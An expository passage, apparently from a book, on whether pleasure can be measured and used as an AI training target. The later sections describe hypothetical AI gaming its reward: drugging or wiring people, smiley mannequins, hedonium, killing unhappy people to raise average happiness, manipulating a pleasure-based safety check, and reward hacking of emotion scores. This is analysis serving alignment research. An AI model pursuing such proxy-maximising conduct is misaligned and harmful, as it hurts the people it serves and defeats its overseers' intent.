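Comparisons like these are fragile because "purpose" may not translate well into Japanese or Indonesian, and people in some countries avoid the top of any scale. Japan's low score may partly reflect a habit of modest answers, though that would not easily explain why some rich countries do well on one question and badly on another. The study is designed to question the same people every year for several years. Many of them will probably become parents, lose jobs or begin caring for a relative in that time, and their answers about happiness and meaning from before the change will already be on record.

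## Brain research on whether pleasantness is one measurable quantity

The curve we drew of Mara's valence assumes that a dull afternoon, a quarrel and a good joke all have a place on one scale. The experience view could be true even if feelings had no common scale, but we often couldn't use it to tell whether Mara gained or lost by leaving her job. A machine built to promote good feeling would also need a way to measure it.

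To add up how good or bad different hours felt, we need to know more than which felt better. We need a neutral point between pleasant and unpleasant, and a unit that is the same size on both sides of it. To compare Mara with her father, we also need that unit to be the same for both of them. People's ratings of their own feelings don't guarantee any of this, so hedonists have reason to hope that brain research will find the quantity underlying the ratings.

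### The case for a single dimension

In *Valence and Value*, Carruthers argues that valence is a natural kind, meaning a category that, like gold, matches a real division in nature. *Values, Valence, and Alignment*, an online post that builds a model of human values out of valence, quotes his evidence at length. Carruthers says that a single brain network, which includes the basal ganglia and the orbitofrontal cortex, processes valence of every sort. *The Experience of Pleasure*, a review of the neuroscience, similarly reports that one circuit seems to be involved in the pleasures of food, sex, drugs, company and music.

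Carruthers also appeals to how people choose between things that have little in common, such as a holiday and a new kitchen. On his account, someone imagines each option and her brain responds with valence, positive for the sunshine and negative for the airport. Her brain adds up these responses, and she usually picks the option with the higher total. Neuroscientists call this shared measure a "common currency". Expectations also seem to affect pains and pleasures through the same mechanisms, and a moderate pain can feel pleasant if someone expected worse.

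The anatomical evidence is weaker than it seems. A brain scan shows activity in regions that contain millions of neurons, so two kinds of pleasure can activate the same region without being amounts of the same quantity.

Carruthers has also qualified his 2018 view that seeming goodness and badness lie on a single continuum. In *On Valence*, he suggests that "common scale" may be a better name than "common currency", because largely separate networks handle positive and negative valence. On this view, we can compare the sizes of the two and trade one off against the other, but they don't lie on one dimension with a midpoint.

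This is awkward for anyone measuring the area under a curve, since the midpoint is where good turns into bad. A hedonist could draw separate curves for pleasure and displeasure, but she would need an exchange rate between them. People do make such trades, as when they put up with a cold walk for the view. But the rate at which they trade may reflect how they make decisions rather than how unpleasant the cold was.

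### Whether painkillers blunt pleasure too

If one drug weakens both pain and pleasure, they may share a mechanism. In *Over-the-Counter Relief From Pains and Pleasures Alike*, Durso, Luttrell and Way (2015) gave people either acetaminophen (paracetamol) or a placebo, then showed them pleasant and unpleasant pictures. People who had taken the drug rated the unpleasant pictures less negatively and the pleasant ones less positively. The drug didn't change their ratings of the colour in the pictures, so it wasn't just making them avoid the ends of every scale.

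Later results are mixed. *Social pain*, a systematic review, found that every acetaminophen trial it covered reported less hurt from rejection than with a placebo. In one trial, people took 1,000 milligrams a day and their hurt feelings slowly declined, with the effect becoming reliable from the ninth day. But these trials tested only negative feelings. *A Social Analgesic?* (Mischkowski, Crocker and Way, 2019) found that the drug reduced the pleasure people took in reading about other people's good fortune. That extends the original finding, but Way worked on both studies, so it isn't an independent replication.

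In *Electrocortical Effects of Acetaminophen during Emotional Picture Viewing*, Garrison recorded the brain's electrical responses to emotional pictures and negative feedback. Contrary to prediction, acetaminophen didn't alter them. This doesn't refute Durso and colleagues, because ratings could change even if these responses don't, though one might expect a drug that dulls feeling to affect the responses somewhat. Nobody seems to have published a direct repeat of Durso and colleagues' experiment with the analysis fixed in advance, and until someone does, the experiment deserves only modest weight. Even if the result were solid, two separate systems could be responding to the same drug, just as alcohol impairs both speech and balance, which are separate abilities.

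### Wanting without liking

In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner discovered that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send a current into certain parts of their brains. Olds assumed the current felt good. Later studies linked this kind of reward-seeking to dopamine, which became known as the brain's pleasure chemical. *Endogenous opioids in the olfactory tubercle and their roles in olfaction* calls this view a common misunderstanding.

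The psychologist Kent Berridge, at the University of Michigan, needed a sign of pleasure that didn't depend on how hard an animal works for something. He used the taste reactivity test, in which researchers run a solution into a rat's mouth through a tube, so the rat doesn't have to seek it out, and film the rat's face. Sweet tastes make rats stick out their tongues rhythmically and lick their paws, while bitter ones make them gape and shake their heads. Human babies make many of the same faces. Berridge calls the positive reactions "liking", in quotation marks because the reactions may not reveal what the rat consciously feels.

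When researchers deplete a rat's dopamine, it stops going after rewards, but it reacts to sugar in its mouth much as before. According to *On the physiology of jouissance*, raising dopamine in people isn't enough to produce pleasure. Berridge concluded that dopamine drives "wanting", the pull towards a reward, and that "liking" depends on something else. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, he describes the circuit for liking as small and fragile, and suggests this may be why intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires.

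The parts of that circuit that can increase liking are called hedonic hotspots. One of them, in the nucleus accumbens, has a volume of about a cubic millimetre. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* reports that injecting an opioid drug into this hotspot tripled rats' liking reactions to sugar, while injecting it into a "coldspot" further back reduced them. But injections anywhere in the area made the rats eat between two and eight times as much as usual, so rats given the drug in the coldspot ate far more while showing less enjoyment of sweetness.

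Murata and Berridge (2026), in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, found another hotspot in a neighbouring region. Three drugs each increased liking there, and one of them, an opioid, also raised activity in two known hotspots. The rats made no pleased faces until the sugar arrived, so the drugs seem to amplify a pleasure rather than create one. These findings fit Carruthers's idea of a shared pleasure network fairly well. But the rats were only tasting sugar, so we can't tell from their faces whether the same hotspots would increase the pleasure of company.

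The human evidence is harder to interpret. In the early 1970s, the psychiatrist Robert Heath implanted electrodes in the brain of a young man known as B-19, whose homosexuality he was trying to "treat". B-19 pressed the button that triggered the stimulation as many as 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when the staff disconnected him. Heath reported that he was euphoric. Berridge and Morten Kringelbach have since argued that the published record contains plenty of evidence of desire and arousal but little that clearly shows pleasure.

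In 1986, Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman who had an electrode implanted for chronic pain. She stimulated herself all day and neglected her family. She asked her relatives to limit her access to the device, then demanded it back. Two cases are weak evidence, and Heath's account is hardly neutral, but her request for limits suggests she wanted the stimulation more than she thought it was worth.

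### What behaviour reveals about pleasure

An observer who judged pleasure by counting button presses would conclude that B-19 was enjoying himself immensely. If Berridge is right, the count measures wanting, not pleasure, as does how often a gambler returns to a slot machine. Anyone who infers what people enjoy from what they keep doing, whether an economist or a machine, is therefore liable to mistake compulsion for enjoyment.

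The rat experiments give us little reason to distrust considered choices, so hedonists have weak grounds for using them to dismiss the survey evidence that people choose against their own expected happiness. Wanting in Berridge's sense is a pull that a reward or a reminder of it can set off, whatever the person thinks of the reward. A student who weighs up two internships, or a daughter who decides after several weeks to go home, is deliberating, not just responding to such a pull.

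These findings also don't show that pleasure is more than one quantity. Carruthers says that every desire combines an urge to act with a valence, and that Berridge's results show that one can change without the other. In *Pleasure and Desire*, he adds that valence enters into decisions directly, whereas the urge does so only indirectly, because resisting it takes effort and is therefore unpleasant. On his account, we can still treat valence as one quantity if we don't measure it by the strength of the urge.

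Berg (2026), in *Why Learning Requires Feeling*, interprets the same experiments differently. He thinks valence simply is prediction error relative to a goal, meaning how far things turn out better or worse than expected, given what someone is trying to achieve. In the theory of machine learning, a standard formula for prediction error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here *r* is the reward just received, V(s) is the total reward expected beforehand, and V(s′) is the total still expected afterwards, which γ discounts for delay. Suppose Mara expects a total reward of 5 from an afternoon. She gets 2 in the first hour and, ignoring the discount, still expects 3 from the rest. Then δ is zero, and if valence were δ, she would feel neither good nor bad during a pleasant hour that went as expected. To avoid results like this, Berg says that someone who expects a large penalty and receives it still feels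 bad, because the penalty thwarts a goal. If so, valence can't be δ alone.

Berg also treats wanting (feeling drawn to a reward) and liking (enjoying it) as two dimensions of felt valence. If he is right, we can't describe the valence of someone who craves a cigarette she won't enjoy with a single number unless we decide how much each dimension counts.

### Whether valence is a natural kind

Emotion Researcher's *Valence* cites evidence from Carruthers suggesting that pleasures that feel different share a common underlying kind. It repeats a joke that mocks the idea of getting the same pleasure from smelling flowers as from an orgasm, and warns that people who laugh at it may be wrong.

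*Is valence a unitary and amodal natural kind?*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, argues that this evidence conflates the pleasant or unpleasant character of an experience with an abstract value that the brain uses to compare options. On this view, the abstract value is the real common currency and accounts for much of the overlap in brain scans. The pleasant or unpleasant character seems to depend partly on which sense is involved. For instance, most of the brain responses that track how pleasant a taste is do not track how pleasant a picture is. Even within vision, responses to pleasant and unpleasant things vary with what people are looking at.

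This seriously challenges the hedonist's arithmetic. The brain may well value the holiday and the kitchen on a single scale, but if that scale belongs to decision-making, it doesn't measure how either would feel. A hedonist can point out that pleasant tastes and pictures do produce some of the same brain responses, and that these could be the pleasantness. To settle this, researchers would have to change how pleasant something feels without changing how much people value it when choosing, or the reverse, and see which brain responses change with it. Berridge's coldspot findings come close, but they separate liking from eating, and a rat that eats more hasn't necessarily compared its options.

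### The Symmetry Theory of Valence

The Qualia Research Institute, a small non-profit in San Francisco, has a much more ambitious proposal. Scientific American's *Why We Need to Study Consciousness*, by a former intern there, sets out its two main assumptions. The first, "qualia formalism", is that every experience has a mathematical structure. The second, "valence realism", is that how pleasant an experience feels is objective and measurable. The institute's *The Symmetry Theory of Valence 2020 Overview* credits the theory to Michael Johnson's *Principia Qualia* (2016), which proposes that if we had a mathematical object that perfectly represented an experience, the object's symmetry would correspond to how pleasant the experience is.

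The more ways we can transform an object and leave it the same, the more symmetrical it is. Four rotations and four reflections leave a square unchanged, so it has eight symmetries, while a non-square rectangle has four. If experiences were as simple as shapes, and if counting symmetries were the right measure, an experience with the symmetries of a square would feel better than one with the symmetries of a non-square rectangle.

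Nobody has such an object for any experience, so the institute relies on a substitute. The neuroscientist Selen Atasoy developed a way to break brain activity down into the natural vibration patterns of the brain's wiring, like breaking a chord into notes. Johnson's colleague Andrés Gómez Emilsson suggested scoring how consonant or dissonant each pair of patterns is and adding up the scores. If the theory and the substitute are both right, the total should rise when people feel good and fall when they suffer.

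A neuroscientist who criticised the theory in 2021 proposed testing it by scanning people while they feel distressed and while they feel peaceful, then comparing the scores. Gómez Emilsson has described a stricter test. If the theory is right, stimulating harmonious patterns across the brain should feel good even when the pleasure centres are suppressed, and activating the pleasure centres should not feel good when something blocks the harmony. He cites recordings of Buddhist meditators in which blissful states coincided with smooth, repeating brain waves, but deep concentration might produce such waves whether or not it is pleasant. Johnson said in 2021 that the institute was analysing scans of meditators and of people who had taken MDMA, that early results were promising, and that it had published nothing peer-reviewed on the question. No decisive test seems to have appeared since.

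Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to make AI safe, thinks the theory ties pleasure to the wrong kind of property. He compares it to claiming to know how well Mario is doing in a computer game from whether the ones and zeros in the console's memory form long runs or alternate rapidly. Even if that were true, he says, it would be a coincidence and not an explanation. He expects suffering to be part of the computations by which a brain steers an animal away from harm.

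Byrnes also asks how symmetry could have the right causes and effects. People in pain say so and try to make it stop, so information about their suffering must reach the circuits that control speech and movement. But a single neuron has no easy way to detect a pattern that spans the whole brain. It is also unclear how signals from an injured hand would reliably make the whole brain less symmetrical. Johnson replies that the brain may tend toward symmetry at every scale, from tiny regions to the whole, so that information could pass between levels. That might work, but he calls it only a hint of an explanation.

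Byrnes finally objects that nobody has said exactly what "symmetry" means here. One suggestion is that symmetrical experiences are those with a short complete description. But someone who can think of nothing except her throbbing toe is having a very simple experience that is also very bad. Johnson answers that the right measure will become obvious once we have a full mathematical theory of consciousness. Until then, we can't test the theory against the toe example or apply it to Mara's afternoons.

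Johnson doesn't present the theory as a moral one. Someone could accept valence realism, and even be able to measure valence perfectly, and still think that friendship is good in itself.

### What scans could show about roles

Brain research could still be useful to defenders of the meaning view. Carruthers notes that beliefs can change the valence of an experience, so that jumping out of an aeroplane is terrifying or exhilarating depending on whether someone trusts her parachute. Researchers could test whether an hour of caring for someone feels different to people who see it as an expression of love than to people who see it as a chore.

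Researchers could also test Dolan's view that purpose is a feeling by checking whether the valence network responds when people judge an activity worthwhile. Mischkowski and colleagues found a hint that such judgements are partly independent of feeling. Acetaminophen reduced the pleasure readers took in other people's good fortune but didn't reliably change how good they judged that fortune to be.

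Suppose someone scanned Mara while her father thanked her and found a strong reward signal. This would be unsurprising, since Carruthers lists signs of liking and admiration, along with food and drink, among the things people find rewarding by nature. If the signal reflected pleasure and not only wanting, a hedonist would say that this pleasure is what makes the role worth having. A defender of the meaning view would say that Mara's brain is responding to something already worthwhile. If there were no signal, the hedonist would conclude that the moment did not benefit her, while the defender of the meaning view could say that looking after her father is still good for her and that she is too tired to enjoy it.

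## Training a machine on how experiences feel

Suppose neuroscientists solved these problems of measurement and could put a number on how pleasant any moment is for the person living it. It would then be fairly easy to turn the experience view into a training target. For each possible action, a machine would predict the valence of every affected mind over time, combine the predictions into one score, and choose the action with the highest score. The simplest version adds everything up:

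S(a) = Σᵢ Σₜ vᵢₜ(a)

Here vᵢₜ(a) is the predicted valence of mind *i* during hour *t* if the machine takes action *a*.

Suppose Mara asks such a machine whether to keep looking after her father or to hire a caregiver and return to work. The table uses invented scores for the 16 hours a day when she and her father are both awake, with 0 as neutral.

| | Mara, per hour | Her father, per hour | Total over 16 hours |
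|---|---|---|---|
| Mara goes on caring | +1 | +2 | 48 |
| Mara returns to work, and he likes the caregiver | +3 | +1 | 64 |
| Mara returns to work, and he dislikes the caregiver | +3 | −1 | 32 |

The machine recommends that Mara take the job if her father will get on with the caregiver, and that she stay if he won't. The two options tie when his hours with the caregiver are exactly neutral. The advice therefore depends on a forecast of his mood, and the table doesn't include what Mara says her life is for.

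### What the target leaves open

The experience view is a theory of what makes each life good, and it doesn't include a way to combine the value of several lives. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, ran into most of the problems this causes after he proposed in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001) that machines should learn to value human happiness.

A designer first has to decide whose minds count. The table leaves out the caregiver, who has feelings too. If the machine could feel, the easiest way for it to raise the total might be to make itself blissful. Hibbard thought it very dangerous to give machines any values in their own interests, but he also held people responsible for the happiness of the machines they build.

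The designer must also choose between the sum and the average. Both rules rank the options the same way as long as the same people exist whatever the machine does. But suppose that Mara is back at work, her father is fairly content at +1, and he dies painlessly. If we ignore her grief, the total falls from 64 to 48, while the average per person rises from 2 to 3. A machine that maximised the average would count his death as an improvement. If he had been at −1, the total would have risen as well, from 32 to 48. Hibbard warned in 2001 that a machine maximising average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people.

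Hibbard's remedy, in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), was to keep counting people after they die, at the lowest possible score. On a scale from −10 to 10, the father's death would then lower the day's total to −112. This removes the incentive to kill him, but it also means that letting someone die could never score higher than keeping him alive, however much he was suffering and however clearly he asked to die. Hibbard thought political debate would have to settle questions like euthanasia.

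Many people think that relieving misery matters more than adding to happiness. In a mailing-list exchange in 2006, Hibbard proposed giving unhappiness extra weight. If each unpleasant hour counted triple, the total in the last row of the table would fall from 32 to 0. A year earlier he had gone further, borrowing from John Rawls to suggest that machines should maximise the happiness of the least happy. Under that rule the first two rows tie, because the worse-off person is at +1 in both. Hibbard recognised that someone inconsolable could take up all the machine's attention. His rule about the dead makes this worse, since the dead would always be the least happy and nothing could help them. The machine would need another rule for passing over people it can't help.

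The sum also rewards the machine for creating happy minds. Each new mind that spends the day at +1 adds 16 to the total, so a machine with enough resources should make as many as it can, even if their lives are only mildly pleasant. Creating someone happier than average still raises the average, so averaging doesn't quite remove every motive to change the number of people, though Hibbard hoped it would.

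These cases also show when the position of the neutral point matters. If we lowered everyone's hourly score by one point, each total in the table would fall by 32 and the ranking would stay the same. But a new mind at +1 would now be at 0, and the machine would have no reason to create it. An error about the neutral point might therefore badly distort a decision about who should exist, even if it had little effect on advice about Mara's job.

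### Worley's model of values as valence

The AI safety researcher Gordon Seidoh Worley has proposed a more formal target, which starts from one person's preferences. Researchers usually infer preferences from behaviour, and for this they need assumptions about how people choose and make mistakes. Worley hopes to weaken those assumptions by looking inside the brain. On his account, a person's values are what it is like to have a brain that keeps adding up valence signals. His model has five steps:

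1. H is a human, and X is the set of all possible states of the world. H(x) is the state *x* as H perceives it.
2. H's brain contains many control systems, and each responds to the perceived state with some amount of valence. Worley represents each response by a function υ and the whole set of them by Υ.
3. A function α combines all these amounts into one number.
4. The result is H's preference function, π(x) = α∘Υ∘H(x), which means that we perceive the state, collect the valences and then combine them. H prefers *x* to *y* if π(x) is greater than π(y).
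5. A machine, A, has a utility function U, which gives each state a number. A and H are aligned if, for every pair of states, π(x) ≥ π(y) exactly when U(x) ≥ U(y).

Suppose an afternoon of caring gives Mara −2 from tiredness, −1 from boredom and +4 from affection, while an afternoon at work gives her only +3 from interest. If α adds these values, π is 1 for caring and 3 for work. An aligned machine must also rank work higher, but it could use any two numbers that preserve this order.

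Because the definition of alignment uses only the order of preference, it doesn't determine how the machine should weigh Mara's preferences against her father's. That requires knowing how much each of them gains or loses. It also doesn't determine which risks the machine should take. Suppose that one machine gives caring a value of 1, work 3 and some ideal arrangement 4, while another gives them 1, 3 and 100. Both are aligned with Mara. If each maximises its expected utility, the first will choose work over an even chance of caring or the ideal arrangement, since the gamble is worth only 2.5 on average. The second will take the gamble, which it values at 50.5.

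A more basic difficulty is that Mara prefers to look after her father. Worley's definition concerns the valence that arises when someone is in a perceived state, so it seems to rank states by how they would feel at the time. One critic pointed out that most people who have never taken heroin don't want to be drugged, even if they would want more once they had started. In his view, valence trains our preferences, but we don't therefore prefer whatever would produce the most valence. Not wanting heroin is still a real preference, and we would have to study behaviour to discover it.

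Worley replied that studying neurons would require smaller assumptions than watching behaviour. Even if that is true, we would still have to decide which valence to measure. If we measured Mara's response to *imagining* each state, the thought of her father alone with a stranger might lower the score for work. The model would then match her choice, but a hedonist like Rawlette would say it was measuring the wrong feelings.

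Worley offers the model as a first attempt that depends on evidence from neuroscience supporting his claims. The model describes a person's values at a single moment and doesn't cover how they should develop. It also ranks every possible state of the world, which no brain could do.

### Byrnes on valence as motivation

Steven Byrnes, who criticised the Symmetry Theory of Valence, has his own account of how values come from valence. In the introduction to his *Valence series*, he describes valence as a signal that the brain attaches to each thought. If the thought "I could open the window" has positive valence, it persists and the person probably opens the window. If the valence is negative, the brain drops the thought and looks for another. Some valence comes from innate drives, such as the drive to eat when hungry. The rest comes from learning, as the brain guesses the valence of a new thought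 from past experience.

Byrnes uses "valence" to mean motivation, not pleasantness. Someone who is cold may find the thought of fetching a sweater appealing without enjoying the walk upstairs. In an appendix to the series, he treats pleasure as a separate brain signal that is central to calculating valence, though he gives a 30 per cent chance that he will later think the appendix is wrong in an important way.

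The difference would change the advice Mara gets. On Byrnes's definition, people do what has positive valence for them almost by definition, so when she left her job, the thought of going home must have had positive valence overall. A machine that tried to satisfy this kind of valence would probably support her choice, whereas one that added up pleasant hours might tell her to hire a caregiver. Anyone who proposes to train a machine on "valence" therefore has to say which they mean.

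In *Valence & Normativity*, Byrnes calls valence the substance from which all our desires and moral judgements are built, but he doesn't think this tells us what anyone's values are. A smoker may dislike her urge to smoke. If you ask about her values, she will probably mention quitting, because speaking makes people think about how they come across. Byrnes is content to define someone's values as roughly what they say when asked, and he accepts that these may have little influence on what they do. A machine trained to satisfy the smoker's urges rather than her professed values would supply her with cigarettes instead of helping her quit.

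Byrnes doubts that everyone would reach the same values after enough reflection. Once someone comes to like a certain way of thinking, she assesses the next idea differently, so the order in which ideas occur to her may affect which values she ends up with. People also differ in the strength of their innate drives, such as compassion and the wish to be admired. If he is right, our brains don't contain a single set of "human values" for a machine to find.

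His own suggestion for AI, in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI*, is to assign valence to the machine's own thoughts rather than measure the valence of anyone else's. He compares this to how a person might become fascinated by the moon because someone she idolises loves it. Developers would let a machine learn about the world until it had the concept of human flourishing, find the internal activity that corresponds to it, and edit the machine so that this activity had very high valence. The plan applies only to future systems that learn the way brains do.

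Byrnes lists many ways the plan might fail. If developers look for the concept by watching what becomes active when a character in a video says "human flourishing", they may instead find the concept of somebody *saying* those words. The concept could also split as the machine learns more or meets unfamiliar situations, and he doesn't know what the machine would then care about. Overall, he can't tell whether the plan would lead to a good future.

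The machine would learn what flourishing is from people, many of whom think that love and achievement are part of it, so the plan doesn't commit anyone to the experience view. A hedonist would have to ask the developers to look for the concept of pleasure instead.

### Whether a theory of valence would simplify the task

Michael Johnson, who devised the Symmetry Theory, argued in 2015 that a precise theory of valence would make it easier to decide what an AI should value. If pleasure is a large part of what people value, or should value, an exact definition of it would settle that part of what the AI should value. Johnson also proposed a more modest use for the theory, as a safety check. Before letting an AI carry out a plan, we could ask how much pleasure there would be afterwards. If there would be much less than now, the plan would probably be a bad idea.

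A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, speaking for herself, was unconvinced. We could build a machine that promotes only pleasure, but she thought nearly everyone would dislike the result. If we want the machine to respect other values too, we need a way to work out what they are, perhaps by leaving the hardest questions to human judgement. That method should also cover pleasure, so we would gain little by defining pleasure in advance. She compared the safety check to asking for the closing price of the Dow Jones index. The check might reveal that something had gone wrong, but a machine could manipulate it.

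Johnson answered that he wasn't recommending purely hedonic values, and that we learn far more about a future from the amount of horrific suffering in it than from a share index. He also thought human judgement was a poor guide to some questions. Some people argue that cows suffer more than we do because they have less intellect to blunt their feelings, and others that they suffer less because they lack self-awareness. Johnson found both arguments plausible and thought only a theory of consciousness could settle the matter.

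Johnson seems right about suffering. Nearly everyone who holds the meaning view also thinks that agony is bad, so they would want to know if a plan would cause a great deal of it. This is a reason to include valence in a target, but it doesn't make it any simpler to choose what else to include.

### Hibbard's proposal and the smiling faces

Hibbard wanted to begin with simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build the results into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them. He preferred this to laws such as Isaac Asimov's, because laws are ambiguous and he worried that a superintelligent machine would look for loopholes.

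Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of superintelligent AI, argued in a 2003 exchange with Hibbard that the proposal had two loopholes of its own. The machine could satisfy its goal by giving people "euphoride", an imaginary drug that makes them blissful, or by making vast numbers of tiny mannequins with happy expressions. The plan would appear to work until the machine was strong enough to replace us with mannequins.

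Hibbard replied that an intelligent machine would have a model of the world that links long-term happiness to family life, friends, freedom and a meaningful vocation. He added that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

Yudkowsky had asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. In 2006, Hibbard objected that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than we do and wouldn't mistake a tiny picture for a person. By then he had also changed the design so that the machine would keep relearning what happiness looks like, and the people it recognised would confirm or correct it.

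Yudkowsky's fullest answer, *Magical Categories*, is about what a machine can learn from examples. Suppose we show a machine three smiles labelled "yes" and various frowns, cats and boats labelled "no". We want it to learn "a happy person's smile", but "anything shaped like a smile" fits the examples equally well. A 256-by-256 black-and-white image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. Each way of sorting these images into "yes" and "no" is a possible concept. Any realistic number of examples is consistent with an astronomical number of these concepts, and which one the machine learns depends on how it generalises.

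Yudkowsky argues that we find it obvious that a molecular smiley face doesn't count as a smile because we already know what we want the concept for. He adds that new technology raises questions that can't be answered from old examples. For example, nobody could learn from pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece whether it is murder to switch off a life-support machine. Even a perfect concept of a human smile wouldn't be enough, since a powerful machine could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. Under Hibbard's revised design, the machine could manufacture things that resemble people agreeing that they are happy.

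Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, notes that several later writers have sided with Hibbard, arguing that a machine that equated happiness with a number of smileys would hardly be intelligent. Today's language models give this reply some support, since they can easily explain why a smiley face isn't a happy person. But a machine can understand what its designers meant while its training still rewards something else. Reinforcement learning produces many examples of reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score highly. The risk is greatest when the scoring system is less sophisticated than the machine it scores.

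Heylighen also doubts that any single measure could work. Following the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, he holds that achieving a goal usually means keeping many connected variables within acceptable limits, and that no computer could work out how every action would affect them all. This is a serious practical problem, but not only for hedonism. A hedonist can hold that only pleasure ultimately matters and still give machines a list of simpler things to protect.

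### Pleasure and nothing else

Some of these disasters produce no happiness. A mannequin feels nothing, and a person whose face is wired into a smile may be in agony. In such cases the machine has maximised a sign of pleasure rather than pleasure itself, and a hedonist will be as horrified as anyone. The examples show how hard it is to specify a goal, and a machine meant to promote friendship or knowledge could fail in the same way.

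People who take Euphoride, however, really do feel wonderful. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described both kinds of failure. A machine told to make us smile might paralyse our faces into a beaming expression. If it were told to make us happy, it might put electrodes in the pleasure centres of our brains or, more effectively, copy our minds into a computer, record a minute of ecstasy and play it on a loop.

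Electrodes are a less clear example than the drug because, if Berridge is right about Heath's patient B-19, they may produce craving without much pleasure. A machine that mistook craving for pleasure would have failed by the hedonist's own standard, so to test hedonism as a theory of value, we have to assume that the pleasure is real.

Robin Lee Powell, another member of the mailing list, put this case to Hibbard in 2006, saying the machine would leave everyone's pleasure centres switched on. Hibbard answered that most people wouldn't recognise this as "long-term life satisfaction", which had been his goal since 2005. We say people have it when they are active and have love, meaningful work and good conversation in their lives, and he expected the machine to apply the same standard.

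This is a sensible answer, but it gives up the experience view. If love and meaningful work matter only because they cause good feeling, the machine may replace them with something that causes more of it. If Hibbard wants the machine to promote them for their own sake, feeling is no longer the only thing that counts. He could instead say that the target is people's own judgement of their lives. But that judgement can improve just because less is expected of someone, as it seems to have done for the unemployed Germans who retired. A machine could likewise raise satisfaction by persuading people to expect less.

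Some hedonists accept the outcome that Powell feared. Matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible is called "hedonium." Bostrom imagined a compromise in which a superintelligence turned nearly all of the accessible universe into hedonium and kept the Milky Way for us. This would sacrifice only a tiny fraction of the total pleasure possible.

Most people recoil from such futures, as most of the participants in Inglis's study did, but they may be reacting to several things at once. To turn the Earth into hedonium, a machine would have to kill everyone. One can object to that and still believe that only feelings make a life good, because the killing follows from adding up pleasure across minds. A cleaner test would keep the same people alive, in lasting bliss and without regrets. If they would still have lost something, the experience view is false. This test closely resembles Nozick's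 experience machine, and our judgements about it have the same weaknesses. In the AI version, however, a machine might make the choice for everybody, including those who would refuse.

### Rewarding a model for a user's emotions

Researchers have tried small versions of Hibbard's idea. In 2018, Natasha Jaques and colleagues recorded people's facial expressions as they looked at sketches drawn by a neural network. They then trained the system to produce sketches it predicted would get more positive expressions. New viewers rated these sketches more highly and reacted to them with more positive expressions. The system could only draw, so the only way it could get a smile was to produce a picture people liked.

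*RLVER* (2025), by a team that included researchers at Tencent, applies the idea to conversation. A second language model simulates a user with a personality, a problem and something they hope to get from talking about it. After each reply from the model in training, the second model estimates how the reply would make that user feel and updates an emotion score. The score at the end of the conversation becomes the reward. Training a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this way raised its score on a test of emotional support from 13.3 to 79.2 out of 100, and it kept most of its ability in mathematics and coding. Training with moderately demanding simulated users sometimes worked better than training with more demanding ones.

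The gain is large, but the test closely resembles the training because both rely on a simulated user's emotion scores. The simulated user presumably feels nothing. Its score is one model's estimate of how a person would react, which makes it the kind of sign of pleasure that Yudkowsky worried about. A model could learn to raise the score in ways that would not move a real person. To find out whether this happens, researchers would need to record how real people feel after talking to the model, and preferably again some weeks later.

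Even if the scores were perfect, the target would be much narrower than the one the experience view requires, because it covers only one person for the length of one conversation. If Mara told such a model that she was exhausted, the model would earn its reward by making her feel better before she logged off. It might do that by listening well, or by assuring her that her father would be fine with a stranger, and in either case his 16 hours wouldn't count toward the score.

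## Training a machine on meanings and roles

An emotion score doesn't capture Mara's remark that looking after her father is what her life is for. A designer who wants to take it into account could train a machine on the roles and meanings of the people it serves, so that it learns what being a daughter involves for Mara. Or the designer could train the machine on the standards of its own role, much as a student nurse learns what makes a good nurse. These are separate tasks, because a machine could understand Mara's devotion perfectly and still be a bad adviser, for example by using what it knew to sell her things.

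### From an interview to a graph

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) of the Meaning Alignment Institute propose Moral Graph Elicitation, a way to collect people's values and turn them into a training target. They want the target to give specific guidance, carry over to new situations and improve as more people contribute. It should also be hard to manipulate, open to inspection and acceptable to the people it affects.

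Following Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria people use in choosing that aren't merely means to something else. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a dear friend may check that it is open and that it suits an intimate conversation. Only the intimacy counts as a value, because it matters to her in itself, while the opening hours are a practical constraint.

The method goes roughly like this:

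1. A language model interviews someone about how a chatbot should answer a difficult question. People often start with a slogan or a rule, so the interviewer asks what good thing the rule protects, or when they last faced a similar choice. It keeps returning to what they *paid attention to* when choosing.
2. The model leaves out the merely instrumental criteria and writes the rest on a "values card", which has a title, a one-line summary and a short list of things to attend to. The person can ask for changes. If an existing card would direct attention to exactly the same things, the person gets that card instead.
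3. The model writes short stories in which a fictional person stops choosing by one card and starts choosing by another. Participants say whether this person has become wiser.
4. Where most of them agree, an arrow joins the less wise card to the wiser one, with a label for the kind of situation it covers. The cards and arrows make up the moral graph.

The cards are meant to be more precise than words like "honesty". Three people who value honesty would each get a different card if one attends to the limits of the evidence behind her claims, another to how his words might mislead, and the third to whether what she is saying feels true to herself.

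"Wiser" also has a special meaning. One card is wiser than another in a given situation if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other, because the wiser card clarifies what was important about the other or balances that against something else. On the question of how to motivate a child, participants thought igniting curiosity was wiser than instilling discipline. Both aim at a sense of achievement, and igniting curiosity is the more effective way to reach it. Participants didn't consider either igniting curiosity or fostering a healthy family environment wiser than the other, since these are different goods, so the graph doesn't rank them.

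Klingefjord and colleagues find the best cards for a situation with PageRank, an algorithm first used to rank web pages by the links between them. If some people judge card B wiser than card A, and others judge C wiser than B, then C gains from both judgements, even if nobody compared it with A. They liken this to filling a job by asking everyone to name the best person they know and following the referrals, instead of holding a vote.

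### The trial and what came after it

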